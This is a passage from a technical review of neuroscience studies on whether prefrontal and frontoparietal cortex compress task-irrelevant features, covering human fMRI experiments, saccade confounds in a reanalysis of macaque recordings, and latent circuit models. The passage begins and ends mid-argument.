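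The link to behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. Flesch and colleagues correlated how closely each participant's choices followed the correct boundaries in the two gardens with the fit of the orthogonal model. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.27 in posterior parietal cortex, 0.36 in mid-cingulate cortex and 0.38 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Without ties, a tau of 0.38 means that the two measures rank 69% of pairs of participants in the same order. Filtering out the irrelevant feature should produce this correlation, but so should a judgement code, because people whose judgements follow the correct rule more closely will also have judgement signals that follow the relevant feature more closely.

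Participants filtered out the irrelevant feature only partly, since it still affected their behaviour. Flesch and colleagues report in the supplement that participants were more accurate and faster when both features called for the same judgement. Some part of the brain must therefore have represented the irrelevant feature.

### Other tasks and other analyses

In *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations*, Bhandari, Keglovits and colleagues (2025) collected far more data per person, scanning 20 people for about 2,000 trials in each of two tasks. In the hierarchical task, a sound indicated which of two pictures determined the correct category. For example, a high number might mean that the participant should judge the face and ignore the scene. In the flat task, the category depended on the combination of the sound and both pictures, so every feature mattered on every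 trial. They also balanced left and right button presses across the trials used to estimate each activity pattern.

In the hierarchical task, classifiers decoded the relevant picture feature from left lateral prefrontal cortex with accuracies of 54.7% and 57.8% in the two contexts, and the irrelevant feature with accuracies of 51.0% and 50.0% (chance was 50%). Accuracy was significantly higher for the relevant feature (t = 5.1). The classifiers for the irrelevant feature were trained in the context where it was irrelevant, so a change of axis between contexts cannot explain the result. This is therefore better evidence than the tree experiment's cross-garden decoding that the irrelevant feature is compressed relative to the relevant one.

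In the flat task, activity in this region also contained information beyond the judgement. Among trials with the same correct category, classifiers could still decode all three features, with accuracies of about 53% to 55%. The hierarchical task does not allow the same check, because the context and the correct category together determine the value of the relevant feature. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the relevant feature could reflect the decision.

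Their evidence on a shared judgement code is mixed. Classifiers trained on the relevant feature in one context performed at chance in the other (49.8%), which suggests separate axes. But in a regression on the region's RDM, both the response category across contexts (t = 3.1) and the context-specific feature (t = 4.0) contributed. A small shared signal may therefore coexist with a context-specific one, and the tree experiment, which had far fewer trials, could easily have missed it.

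A reviewer objected that Bhandari and colleagues repeatedly treated a failure to reject the null hypothesis as evidence for it. In the reviewer's example, they had inferred from a non-significant difference that task relevance did not shape the representation in auditory cortex. They agreed to write instead that they had found no evidence of such an effect. The same caution applies to the irrelevant features in prefrontal cortex. An accuracy of 51.0% is compatible with a weak representation, so the significant difference supports a reduction but not complete removal.

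*Spatial and feature-selective attention interact to drive selective coding in frontoparietal cortex* (Dermody, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) compared the coding of the same feature when it was relevant and when it was irrelevant. Thirty people looked at the centre of a screen while a coloured, spiky object appeared on each side. In each run, they judged either the colour or the shape of the object on one side. Across 13 frontoparietal regions, classifiers could decode the attended object's colour only when participants judged colour, and its shape only when they judged shape. The classifiers could not decode either feature of the ignored object.

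For the unreadable features, the Bayes factors favoured no coding by more than ten to one. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Here the alternative to no coding included only effects of at least half a standard deviation, so the result is evidence against substantial coding of irrelevant features but does not rule out weaker coding.

The results from early visual cortex give a reason not to conclude that irrelevant features are absent when classifiers cannot decode them. The classifiers could not decode these features there either, although an earlier study with the same task had briefly detected all the stimulus features in occipital cortex using magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity at a much finer timescale than functional MRI. Dermody and colleagues point out that functional MRI could have missed such early activity. Their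 classifiers also had to work for objects on both the left and the right, which made them less sensitive to codes tied to a location. Both limitations could also have hidden irrelevant features in frontoparietal cortex.

The readable signal also reflected more than the attended feature. Each feature had four levels, two on either side of the category boundary. Classifiers separated levels two steps apart better than levels three steps apart, the opposite of what a plain feature code predicts. The levels three steps apart were both easy to judge, while those two steps apart differed in difficulty. A classifier trained to tell easy from hard reds could also tell easy from hard greens, and vice versa, with accuracies of 64% to 74% depending on the region. Classifiers trained to tell red from green regardless of difficulty averaged only 55%, and the equivalent result for shape favoured an absence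 of coding. Much of the apparent advantage of relevant features may therefore come from the difficulty of judging them. Dermody and colleagues note that the remaining colour signal coincides with the decision.

Ritz and Shenhav (2024), in *Orthogonal neural encoding of targets and distractors supports multivariate cognitive control*, found that the brain clearly still represented a distracting feature. Participants judged the colour of moving dots while the direction of motion either agreed or conflicted with the correct response. The intraparietal sulcus represented the strength of the colour and motion signals along orthogonal axes, which can limit interference without removing the distractor. The motion signal may still have been partially compressed, and testing this would require comparing it with the motion signal in a task where motion is relevant. The result also concerns how strong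 the evidence was, whereas the tree models describe which level of a feature was present.

On compression, the tree experiment and the studies by Bhandari and colleagues and Dermody and colleagues all found that frontoparietal activity distinguishes the levels of a feature better when that feature determines the answer. All three balanced or randomised the buttons, so movement is an unlikely explanation. None of them fully separates the relevant feature from the judgement it determines. Ritz and Shenhav's finding makes it implausible that the brain generally removes distractors completely.

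Even if the difference reflects the features themselves, it may not be due to suppression. Bhandari and colleagues also varied features that were irrelevant in both tasks, such as the hair length of the faces. With one exception among the scenes, they found no reliable evidence that left lateral prefrontal cortex encoded these features. If that region carries little information about a feature until a task makes it relevant, context may add information about the relevant feature more than it removes information about the irrelevant one.

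## The monkey result and the response signal that can explain it

In the tree experiment, the "plant" and "don't plant" options swapped sides at random, so neither leaves nor branches predicted which button a participant would press. The monkey experiment that Flesch and colleagues reanalysed has this safeguard for only one of its two features. When the other feature is relevant, it determines which way the monkey should move its eyes.

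### The dots task and the recordings

Mante and colleagues showed two macaques, A and F, a patch of moving red and green dots. On each trial, some of the dots drifted together to the left or right, and one of the two colours was more common. Motion and colour each had six levels, with three strengths in each direction. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated whether to judge motion or colour.

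A red target and a green target appeared on opposite sides 350 milliseconds before the dots, which stayed on for 750 milliseconds. After a delay, the monkey chose a target with a saccade, a rapid eye movement. In the motion context, the correct target was the one on the side the dots had moved towards, whatever its colour, so the correct saccade for rightward motion was always to the right. In the colour context, the correct target was the one that matched the dots' main colour. The target colours swapped sides at random, so the correct saccade for red dots was to the left on half the colour trials and to the right on the other half.

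The electrodes were in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select and execute saccades. They recorded 1,402 units across the two monkeys, some single neurons and others small groups of neurons whose signals could not be separated. Mante and colleagues recorded most of the units in separate sessions.

### What the reanalysis found

For each monkey, Flesch and colleagues pooled the units as if they had been recorded together. They sorted trials into 72 conditions (six motion levels, six colour levels and two contexts), averaged the activity from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and computed Euclidean distances between the averages. They then fitted the model RDMs from the human analysis, with motion and colour in place of leaves and branches. To obtain p-values, they shuffled the trial labels 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled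 data gave a larger coefficient. The paper's text reports these results:

| Model | Monkey A | Monkey F |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |
| Grid | p = 0.027 | p = 0.004 |
| Colour only | p = 0.006 | p < 0.0001 |

The orthogonal model fitted best in monkey A and the colour-only model in monkey F. Flesch and colleagues focused on monkey A because monkey F's units responded very weakly to motion, even when it was relevant. The claim that monkeys share the human geometry therefore rested mainly on one animal.

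A small p-value in the shuffling test rules out chance as the source of the geometry, but not a response confound. Shuffling the labels breaks every link between conditions and activity, including any link that exists only because some conditions require a particular saccade.

Two further results seemed to support gating in monkey A. A linear classifier could decode the relevant feature (p < 0.0001), but its performance on the same feature in the other context, where that feature was irrelevant, was not significant (p = 0.064). About 65% of the units with significant responses were selective for colour only in the colour context or for motion only in the motion context. Flesch and colleagues concluded that irrelevant information was at least partly compressed, whereas Mante and colleagues had found it largely intact in the same recordings.

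### Two differences between the analyses

In the joint note, released in June 2023, Flesch and colleagues trace the disagreement to two differences in method.

The two analyses define colour differently. The 2022 analysis sorted trials by the colour of the dots, red or green, whereas Mante and colleagues had sorted them by the side that the colour favoured. Under their scheme, red dots count as evidence for "left" when the red target is on the left and for "right" when it is on the right, so trials with identical dots can fall into different groups. Motion has the same label in both schemes.

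These schemes correspond to different ideas about how the monkey decides. The monkey could gather evidence for "red" or "green" and then look for the matching target, or it could first convert colour into evidence for a side and then gather evidence for a saccade. The two analyses therefore measured different colour variables, and the note cautions against comparing their results directly.

The other difference is that Mante and colleagues separated out activity related to the monkey's choice, which was a saccade, before estimating the motion and colour signals, whereas the 2022 analysis did not. Because the target sides were balanced, the saccade could not contaminate the 2022 results for colour, but it could contaminate those for motion. Mante and colleagues had also found that the upcoming saccade was the dominant signal in these recordings. According to the note, this signal should inflate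 the distance between leftward and rightward motion when motion is relevant but not when it is irrelevant, which looks like compression of irrelevant motion.

### How a saccade signal imitates compression

An example with invented signal strengths and no gated features shows how large this effect can be. Let m be 1 for rightward and −1 for leftward motion, k be 1 for red and −1 for green dots, and t be 1 when the red target is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The saccade, r, is 1 for right and −1 for left. If the monkey makes no errors, r = m in the motion context and r = k·t in the colour context.

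Suppose the population carries motion, colour and the saccade on three perpendicular axes, with strengths 1, 1 and 3. Its activity on any trial is then (m, k, 3r). The 2022 analysis ignored t, so each condition averages over both target arrangements:

| Context | Activity on one trial | Average over target sides |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | (m, k, 3m) | (m, k, 3m) |
| Colour | (m, k, 3kt) | (m, k, 0) |

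When trials are averaged, the signals for left and right saccades cancel in the colour context but not in the motion context, where every trial with rightward motion ends in a right saccade. The distance between opposite motions is therefore √(2² + 6²) = 2√10 ≈ 6.3 when motion is relevant and 2 when it is irrelevant. The distance between opposite colours is 2 in both contexts.

Motion appears to shrink to less than a third of its size when it becomes irrelevant, although its signal has strength 1 throughout. Colour does not shrink when it becomes irrelevant. But within the motion context, irrelevant colour (2) looks strongly compressed relative to relevant motion (6.3), while within the colour context the two features are equal. In this example, motion therefore looks compressed when each feature is compared across contexts, and colour looks compressed when the two features are compared within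 the motion context.

With a saccade signal of strength R, the distance between opposite motions in the motion context is 2√(1 + R²), so even R ≈ 1.7 is enough to make irrelevant motion look half its relevant size. Errors weaken the effect because they reduce the averaged saccade signal to R(2p − 1), where p is the proportion of trials the monkey gets right at a given motion strength. With R = 3, the averaged signal is 0.6 at 60% correct and 3 at 100%, so the distance in the motion context should be inflated most for strong, easy motion.

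Mante and colleagues reported a related effect in 2013, in a recurrent network that received both inputs at full strength in both contexts. They used regression to estimate the direction of the motion signal in the network's activity. In the colour context, the estimate closely matched the true input direction. In the motion context, the network was accumulating motion evidence, so the estimate had a strong component along the choice axis.

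### The colour results are harder to explain

The constructed example can be compared with the model RDMs by placing the two contexts 1 apart on a further axis, as the models do, and using two levels per feature. The resulting distances correlate 0.54 with the orthogonal model and 0.34 with the grid model, so a population without gating resembles the orthogonal model more closely than the grid model. But the distances correlate almost as well (0.53) with a motion-only model, and slightly negatively (−0.05) with a colour-only model.

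That is a poor match for monkey A, where the colour-only model had a significant positive coefficient. The p-values come from a multiple regression, so they are not directly comparable with these correlations, but a regression on the constructed distances also gives the motion-only model a larger coefficient than the colour-only model. With squared distances, this order reverses only if the colour signal is more than 1.8 times as strong as the motion signal. A strong colour signal that does not depend on context could therefore account for the colour-only result in monkey A, but it would have to be assumed in addition to the saccade.

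The problem is worse if the frontal eye field represents colour as evidence for a side, as Mante and colleagues assumed. This signal is k·t, which cancels when the analysis averages over target arrangements, so an analysis that sorts trials by dot colour would find no colour signal in either context.

A different confound could produce the missing colour effect. Suppose the population also represents the colour of the target that the monkey chooses. In the colour context, the chosen target has the same colour as the dots. In the motion context, it is red on half the trials and green on the other half, whatever the dots' colour, so the signal cancels. This mirrors what the saccade does for motion. The table shows the distances in each case, with strength 3 for the saccade and the chosen colour and strength 1 for everything else:

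| Signals carried along with motion | Motion: relevant, irrelevant | Colour: relevant, irrelevant | Correlation with orthogonal | Correlation with motion only | Correlation with colour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot colour, saccade | 6.3, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.54 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Side favoured by colour, saccade | 6.3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Dot colour, saccade, chosen colour | 6.3, 2 | 6.3, 2 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

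The last row closely reproduces the orthogonal geometry. Both features appear compressed when irrelevant, although neither is gated. But the chosen colour is a judgement about the dots, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as the human data. The joint note raises the possibility that monkeys accumulate evidence for "red" or "green", but its explanation of the spurious compression relies on the saccade.

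Flesch and colleagues report that simulations of late selection reproduce the RDM results, but the note does not include these simulations. Their details matter because the network in the 2013 paper had no red and green targets, and its colour input directly favoured one of two responses. To imitate the reanalysis, the simulation had to link this input to dot colour, and the first two rows of the table show that the choice of link affects which model fits best. Publishing this assumption and the fitted coefficients for every model would show whether late selection reproduces the whole pattern or only the good fit of the orthogonal model.

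Monkey F is the hardest case to explain. Mante and colleagues found that its activity along the choice and motion axes closely matched monkey A's, so in the motion context a strong saccade signal should make its units look highly selective for motion in the 2022 analysis. But Flesch and colleagues describe these units as only very weakly sensitive to motion. Mante and colleagues did find that colour and choice were hard to separate in this monkey, as their regression coefficients correlated at 0.85 across units. However, they defined colour by the side it favoured, and that signal should cancel when trials are sorted by dot colour. The joint note does not discuss the monkeys separately, so the strong colour coding in monkey F remains unexplained.

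### Timing, decoding and single units

In their 2022 paper, Flesch and colleagues anticipated a conflict with the earlier analysis by Mante and colleagues and offered an explanation based on timing. When they repeated the fits for the early, middle and late parts of the dots period, the geometry changed from grid-like to orthogonal. They proposed that units integrate the irrelevant feature more slowly than the relevant one, and that the context signal suppresses what is left of the irrelevant signal during the delay. If so, Mante and colleagues could be right about the early inputs while gating shapes the later activity.

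A growing saccade signal predicts the same sequence. In the constructed example, the motion and colour signals can stay fixed while only R increases:

| Saccade strength R | Relevant motion distance | Irrelevant motion distance | Correlation with grid | Correlation with orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The timing of the saccade signal in the recordings fits this account. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, could decode the upcoming choice with better than 95% accuracy by 300 to 350 milliseconds after the dots appeared. The 2022 analysis began its window at 300 milliseconds because the tasks were most distinct in that part of the trial, but the saccade signal had also become strong by then.

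Raw distances over time would be more informative than model fits, because they show whether the relevant distance grows or the irrelevant one shrinks. But this test is limited while the dots are on the screen. In the recurrent gating model from the 2022 paper, activity representing the irrelevant feature still grows during this period, only more slowly, and fades after the dots disappear. The model therefore predicts absolute shrinkage only during the delay, which the 300–600 millisecond window does not include.

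The same objection applies to the decoding result. In the constructed example, with equal noise on every axis, the best linear classifier for relevant motion projects activity onto (1, 0, 3)/√10, which lies mostly along the saccade axis. Relevant motion shifts this projection by 3.2 in either direction, but irrelevant motion shifts it by only 0.32, so the classifier could easily miss irrelevant motion even though the population encodes it at full strength.

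A classifier trained on colour in the colour context, by contrast, would learn the true colour axis and work equally well in the motion context. The saccade account therefore predicts that decoding will transfer between contexts for colour but not for motion. The 2022 paper gives a single p-value of 0.064 for the irrelevant feature, so it does not test this prediction. If colour decoding also failed to transfer, there would have to be another cause, such as gating or a signal for the chosen colour.

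Flesch and colleagues regressed each single unit's mean activity on motion and colour, separately for each context and without a term for the saccade. The activity of a unit that responds only to the upcoming saccade would follow motion in the motion context, but in the colour context it would average to the same value for every stimulus. The regression would therefore classify the unit as selective for motion only when motion is relevant, as expected of a gated motion unit.

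But this mistake would produce too many units that appear specific to the motion context, whereas the paper reports a strong bias towards the colour context. This bias is the best evidence in the reanalysis that saccades do not explain the whole result. It does not establish gating, because units that signal the chosen colour would be misclassified in the same way.

Flesch and colleagues also report that the responses of task-specific units followed the relevant features, and that a model of the two separate rules fit these responses better than a model of one combined rule (z = 4.6). This adds little, because they had defined task-specific units as those with significant coefficients only for relevant features. Choosing units that way makes the result likely even if the population contains the continuous mixture of responses that Mante and colleagues observed.

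### What remains after the note

The note does not withdraw the human result, because the random button assignments kept this motor signal out of the tree experiment. The network simulations are also unaffected, since they did not depend on the monkey recordings.

The note describes the monkey data as consistent with largely uncompressed inputs, which still allows some compression. Aoi and colleagues modelled choice alongside the stimulus features and found that the decoded values in monkey A were slightly closer to zero when a feature was irrelevant, which they took as a sign of some gating. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, likewise found that a model with subtle contextual changes to the inputs explained the recordings as well as one with context-dependent recurrent dynamics.

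If irrelevant features are mostly intact in the monkeys but compressed in humans, the difference needs explaining. The note suggests it could come from the recording method, stimuli, species or brain area. Alternatively, much of the human effect could be a judgement signal, in which case the two datasets may differ less than they seem to in how compressed the irrelevant features are.

### Analyses that could settle the monkey result

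The recordings and the 2022 analysis code are public, so researchers could test the saccade explanation without new experiments.

The simplest change would be to sort trials by target arrangement as well, which doubles the number of conditions to 144. There is enough data for this, since monkey A completed about 163,000 trials in 80 sessions, or roughly 14 per condition in an average session. In the colour context, the same dots would then appear in two conditions that call for opposite saccades. In the constructed example, these two conditions are 6 apart, and that distance directly measures the saccade signal. If they were close together in the recordings, the response confound would be too small to explain the result.

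An analyst could then add a response RDM, in which two conditions are far apart if they call for different saccades. With squared distances, a regression that includes this RDM recovers the constructed example exactly and gives the orthogonal model a coefficient of zero. If irrelevant features really were gated, that coefficient would stay positive. A second RDM for the chosen target's colour would test the other confound in the same way.

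Another option is to remove the saccade axis from the activity before computing distances. The axis should come from colour-context trials that are left out of the RDM, because in that context left and right saccades occur equally often with each direction of motion. In the constructed example, the motion and colour distances are then both 2 in each context.

Removing an axis can also discard real feature signals. If the motion axis were at 45 degrees to the saccade axis, removing the saccade axis would shorten the motion distance from 2 to 1.4 in both contexts. Comparing motion with itself across contexts would still give the right answer, but motion would wrongly look weaker than colour. The method could also hide gating. In the early-selection model that Mante and colleagues tested, relevant motion pushes activity along the choice axis, so removing that axis would remove the effect. Finding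 no compression after the removal is therefore informative only if a clear motion signal remains.

Both corrections assume that a saccade to the right has the same direction in activity space in both contexts. Mante and colleagues found that the choice axis was largely stable, which supports this assumption. If part of the saccade signal were specific to the motion context, it would be absent from the colour trials, and on correct motion trials it could not be separated from the effect of dot direction.

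Error trials do not separate the feature signal from the saccade in monkey A, even though the monkey looks in the opposite direction to the motion on those trials. Aoi and colleagues found that only the weakest stimuli produced enough errors to analyse, and that on those trials the decoded stimulus also changed sign, as if the monkey had misperceived it. Separating the two fully would require a new version of the task in which motion, like colour, indicates a target that can appear on either side. For example, one symbol could stand for leftward motion and another for rightward motion, with their positions swapping at random.

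## What regression and circuit models find in prefrontal recordings

An RDM combines all dimensions of the recorded activity, so its distances reflect any saccade signal as well as the features. An alternative is to find a separate axis for each task variable and measure activity only along that axis. Three analyses of the recordings from monkeys A and F took this approach and reached different conclusions about how much of the irrelevant feature remains.

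### One axis for each task variable

Mante and colleagues modelled the activity of each unit as a weighted sum of the task variables:

activity = β₁·choice + β₂·motion + β₃·colour + β₄·context + constant

A unit's β₂ measures how strongly its activity changes with motion when the other variables stay fixed. The β₂ values of all units form a direction in the activity space. The other weights likewise give directions for choice, colour and context.

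On correct trials in the motion context, the choice matches the direction of motion. The regression can still separate the two because it also includes error trials and trials from the colour context, and because motion varies in strength while choice has only two values.

To reduce noise, Mante and colleagues kept only the part of each direction that lay within the first 12 principal components of the activity. They then made the directions perpendicular to one another. If **c** is a choice axis of length 1 and **m** is the motion direction from the regression, the motion axis points along

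**m** − (**m**·**c**)**c**

For example, if **c** is (1, 0) and **m** is (2, 1), the motion axis is (0, 1). A saccade signal along (1, 0) then has no effect on the measured motion signal.

The drawback is that any motion signal along the choice axis now counts as choice. If a gate let only relevant evidence through, and that evidence pushed activity straight towards a choice, the motion axis would show nothing in either context. Mante and colleagues therefore also traced the activity over time. Under this kind of early selection, activity should move straight along the choice axis. The recorded activity instead followed an arc, which bent further from the choice axis when the motion or colour signal was stronger. The arcs were similar in size whether or not the feature was relevant.

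Mante and colleagues also found evidence against another way a circuit could select a feature, which is to change the angle between the feature's axis and the choice axis. When motion is relevant, for example, the motion axis might turn towards the choice axis, or the choice axis might turn towards the motion axis. But when they estimated the axes separately in each context, the two sets spanned largely the same space. The exception was colour in monkey F, where they could neither accept nor reject early selection because colour was so hard to separate from choice.

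### Selecting an input after it arrives

Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task to find out how a circuit could ignore an input that reaches it at full strength. The network, as in the account by Pagan and colleagues, accumulates evidence along a line, and an input pulse **i** has a lasting effect of **s**·**i**, where **s** is the selection vector.

Suppose the line runs along (1, 0) and a pulse of motion evidence displaces the activity by (1, 1). In both contexts, the pulse initially moves the activity 1 unit along the line. The activity then returns to the line on a path perpendicular to the selection vector, so the outcome depends on the context:

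| Context | Selection vector | Activity after the pulse | Activity once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Colour | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The return to the line doubles the initial effect in the motion context and cancels it completely in the colour context. A colour pulse of (1, −1) would have a lasting effect of 2 in the colour context and 0 in the motion context.

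During the pulse, both features are equally strong and at the same angles to the line in both contexts. Only the movement after the pulse differs. An RDM computed after several pulses would still show larger distances for the relevant feature, because its evidence has accumulated along the line. Late selection therefore produces some apparent compression unless the analyst separates accumulated evidence from the incoming signal.

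The network's motion and colour signals lasted as long as the inputs, whereas the monkeys' signals returned almost to the choice axis by the time the dots disappeared. Mante and colleagues suggested that the inputs to prefrontal cortex weaken once the monkey has decided.

### Signals that move to another axis

Aoi and colleagues found that the signals had not faded but changed direction. Their method allows each variable to have several axes, and it describes a population's activity over a trial as

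**Y** = x₁**W**₁**S**₁ + x₂**W**₂**S**₂ + … + noise

Here **Y** is a table of activity by neuron and time, and x₁ is the value of the first variable, such as the strength of motion. The columns of **W**₁ are that variable's axes, and **S**₁ describes how activity along each axis changes over time. Aoi and colleagues chose the number of axes with a criterion that balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters.

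Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and in monkey A at least three. Motion and colour signals first grew along one axis and then mostly rotated into others, although this rotation was not clear for colour in monkey F. The first axis resembled the single axis in the 2013 analysis, which explains why the signals had seemed to vanish. With the additional axes, Aoi and colleagues could follow both relevant and irrelevant features for as long as the dots were visible.

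An RDM would still have registered these signals, but it cannot show whether a signal has moved to an axis that affects the choice or to one that does not.

### A circuit in place of a regression

In a regression, motion, colour and choice are separate terms that do not influence each other. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, instead fitted a small circuit in which they can. Their latent circuit model has three equations:

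**y** = **Qx**

d**x**/dt = −**x** + f(**w**_rec **x** + **w**_in **u**)

**z** = **w**_out **x**

The vector **x** contains the activity of eight nodes: two for context, two for motion, two for colour and two for choice. The nodes receive the task inputs **u** through the weights **w**_in and influence each other through the recurrent weights **w**_rec. The function f makes each node a rectified linear unit. The output **z** is the circuit's decision. **Q** spreads the activity of the eight nodes across all the recorded neurons. Each column of **Q** is one node's axis in the activity space, and the columns are perpendicular to one another.

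An optimisation routine adjusts **Q** and all the weights together to match both the recorded activity and the required decisions. The motion axis is therefore a direction in which activity behaves like a motion node in a circuit that performs the task, rather than simply the direction that best predicts motion.

### Tests in networks with known connections

Langdon and Engel first tested the method on 200 trained recurrent networks with different random starting weights. The networks in the main analysis had 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. Red always favoured a right choice and green a left one, unlike in the monkey task, where the coloured targets changed sides.

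They fitted 100 circuits to each network and kept the ten that best matched held-out data. In the network they describe in most detail, the circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity. Its context nodes acted as a gate, with the motion context node inhibiting both colour nodes and the colour context node inhibiting both motion nodes.

The ten best circuits for any one network were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their connections. Circuits for different networks fell into three groups, all of which suppressed the irrelevant feature. One group treated left and right evidence about equally, while the other two favoured one side.

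A good fit to activity does not guarantee that a network works the way the fitted circuit does, so Langdon and Engel also examined the networks' connections. If the circuit is correct, a network's recurrent weights **W**_rec should satisfy

**Q**ᵀ**W**_rec**Q** = **w**_rec

When projected onto the eight axes, the large network's connections should match the small circuit's. The two sets of weights correlated at 0.89, even though the fitting procedure had not used the large network's connections.

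An experimenter can use the same relationship to change one connection of the small circuit inside the large network. Adding a multiple of **q**ᵢ**q**ⱼᵀ to the network's weights alters the link from node j to node i, where **q**ᵢ and **q**ⱼ are the two nodes' columns of **Q**. When Langdon and Engel weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes this way, colour began to influence the network's choices in the motion context, as expected from the circuit. When they weakened the link from the red node to the right-choice node, the network chose right less often in the colour context.

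These interventions are strong evidence that the networks used the inferred gate. Langdon and Engel also found a context-dependent selection vector in the same networks, which they regard as a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. This complicates the contrast with late selection, because a selection vector that changes with context does not rule out suppression somewhere in the circuit.

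### Suppression in both monkeys

Langdon and Engel then fitted the model to the recordings from monkeys A and F. Their main text gives 727 neurons for monkey A and 574 for monkey F. According to their methods section, the dataset contained 762 and 640 units, of which 483 and 323 had enough correct trials in all 72 conditions to be included in the fit.

Along the circuit's axes, both features were weaker when irrelevant, in both monkeys. The p-values ranged from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the test statistics are easier to interpret. There were 36 conditions in each context, which gives 1,296 ways to pair a condition in which a feature was relevant with one in which it was irrelevant. The reported statistics imply that the feature's signal was stronger in the relevant condition in the following shares of these pairs:

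| Feature | Monkey A | Monkey F |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 91% | 79% |
| Colour | 94% | 85% |

These shares measure how consistent the difference was, but not how large. The fitted connections also resembled those in the artificial networks, with context nodes inhibiting the irrelevant sensory nodes.

The circuit accounted for 88% of the variance along its own axes in monkey A and 76% in monkey F, but these axes contained only 11.0% and 7.0% of the total variance in the recordings. The rest is partly noise but may also include signals about the irrelevant feature. The irrelevant feature could therefore be suppressed along the circuit's axes and still be largely intact in an RDM computed from all the units.

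To find out why earlier methods had found so little suppression, Langdon and Engel refitted the model with all recurrent weights set to zero, so that, as in a regression, the nodes could not influence one another. Irrelevant features were less suppressed along the new axes, which contained just 0.6% and 1.1% of the total variance.

This comparison shows that the same recordings contain both kinds of axis, but not which kind affects the monkey's behaviour. If each sensory node receives only its own input, a model without recurrent weights cannot reduce a node's activity when its feature is irrelevant. The fit will therefore favour axes on which the feature is equally strong in both contexts. The choice nodes would also receive no evidence, so the model could not capture the choice signal, which is the strongest task signal in these recordings. That could explain much of the difference in variance.

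### One population, three answers

Langdon and Engel used the artificial networks to test which axis matters. They trained a linear decoder to predict the direction and strength of motion from a network's activity, using trials from both contexts. Irrelevant motion was as strong as relevant motion along the decoder's axis, but in the same activity it was clearly suppressed along the circuit's motion axis.

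They then stimulated the network equally along each axis. Pushing activity along the circuit's axis shifted the network's choices in the motion context, as extra rightward motion would, but pushing it along the decoder's axis had little effect. The network still carried the irrelevant feature, but in a direction that hardly influenced its choices.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let m be 1 for rightward and −1 for leftward motion, and suppose a population carries motion on two perpendicular axes. The first always has the value m. The second has the value m when motion is relevant and 0 when it is not, and only the second affects the choice:

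| Measurement | Motion relevant | Motion irrelevant | Apparent suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the first axis | 2 | 2 | None |
| Distance along the second axis | 2 | 0 | Complete |
| Distance in the full space | 2.8 | 2 | 29% |

If noise is low, a decoder that must work in both contexts will rely on the first axis, because the second carries no information about motion in the colour context. A model that must explain the choices will rely on the second axis. An RDM uses both axes and gives an intermediate result.

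An analysis can therefore report suppression that isn't there, and it can also miss real suppression, as when a decoder reads the feature from an axis that the gate does not affect. Either result is hard to interpret until the analyst has shown what else varies along the axis used and whether activity along it affects the choice.

Barbosa and colleagues found a geometry like this in the auditory cortex of rats, where both sounds shared one axis and relevance added another. Their trained networks predicted that the cortex would contain two groups of neurons, each passing on its preferred feature in a different context, and the recordings confirmed this. They also built a model of two connected areas in which input from prefrontal cortex switched between the groups, showing that a gate in sensory cortex can control what reaches other areas without changing the connections between areas.

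### Does the circuit model favour suppression?

The latent circuit must both match the recordings and perform the task. With only eight nodes and fixed connections, it can most directly ignore a feature by inhibiting that feature's nodes. The fit may therefore favour axes along which the irrelevant feature is weak, even if the monkey's brain selects features in another way. Langdon and Engel report a marked trade-off between performing the task and matching the monkey data, and they set the balance so that the circuit still performed well.

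They tested whether the task alone determined the result by shuffling the neural responses across conditions while leaving the inputs and correct decisions unchanged. Circuits fitted to the shuffled data could still perform the task, but their connections were less similar to those of the best original circuit than were the connections from repeated fits to the real data. The recordings therefore influenced the inferred connections.

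This control does not show that the suppression itself came from the recordings. The circuits fitted to shuffled data might all inhibit irrelevant features and differ only in their other connections. A more direct test would compare how strongly context nodes inhibit sensory nodes in the real and shuffled fits.

The tests on artificial networks leave a similar gap. They show that the method can recover suppression when it is present, but all 200 networks used suppression. To estimate how often the method gives false positives, researchers would need to apply it to networks built to leave irrelevant features intact, such as the one described above with fixed inputs and a changing selection vector.

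### A choice signal could still remain

Langdon and Engel defined colour by the side it favoured, as Mante et al. and Aoi et al. had done. Their result for colour therefore does not directly support the 2022 analysis by Flesch et al., which sorted trials by the colour of the dots.

This definition also removes the safeguard of changing the target sides, because relevant colour, like relevant motion, now always matches the saccade on correct trials. Langdon and Engel fitted only correct trials, so a saccade signal could make both features look stronger when they are relevant.

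To reduce this risk, the model has separate nodes for choice, with axes perpendicular to the sensory ones. Langdon and Engel also report that correlations with choice did not cause the suppression. But the circuit has only two choice nodes, while Aoi and colleagues found that the choice signal in monkey A occupied at least three dimensions. If the two nodes don't capture all of this signal, the rest could appear on the motion or colour axis.

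Suppose the value along the motion axis is m + 0.5r, where r is 1 for a right saccade and −1 for a left one. The motion signal itself is equally strong in both contexts. For rightward motion, the values are:

| Trials | Saccade | Value along motion axis |
|---|---|---|
| Motion context, correct | Right | 1.5 |
| Colour context, correct, average of all | Left or right equally often | 1 |
| Colour context, features conflict, correct | Left | 0.5 |
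| Colour context, features conflict, error | Right | 1.5 |

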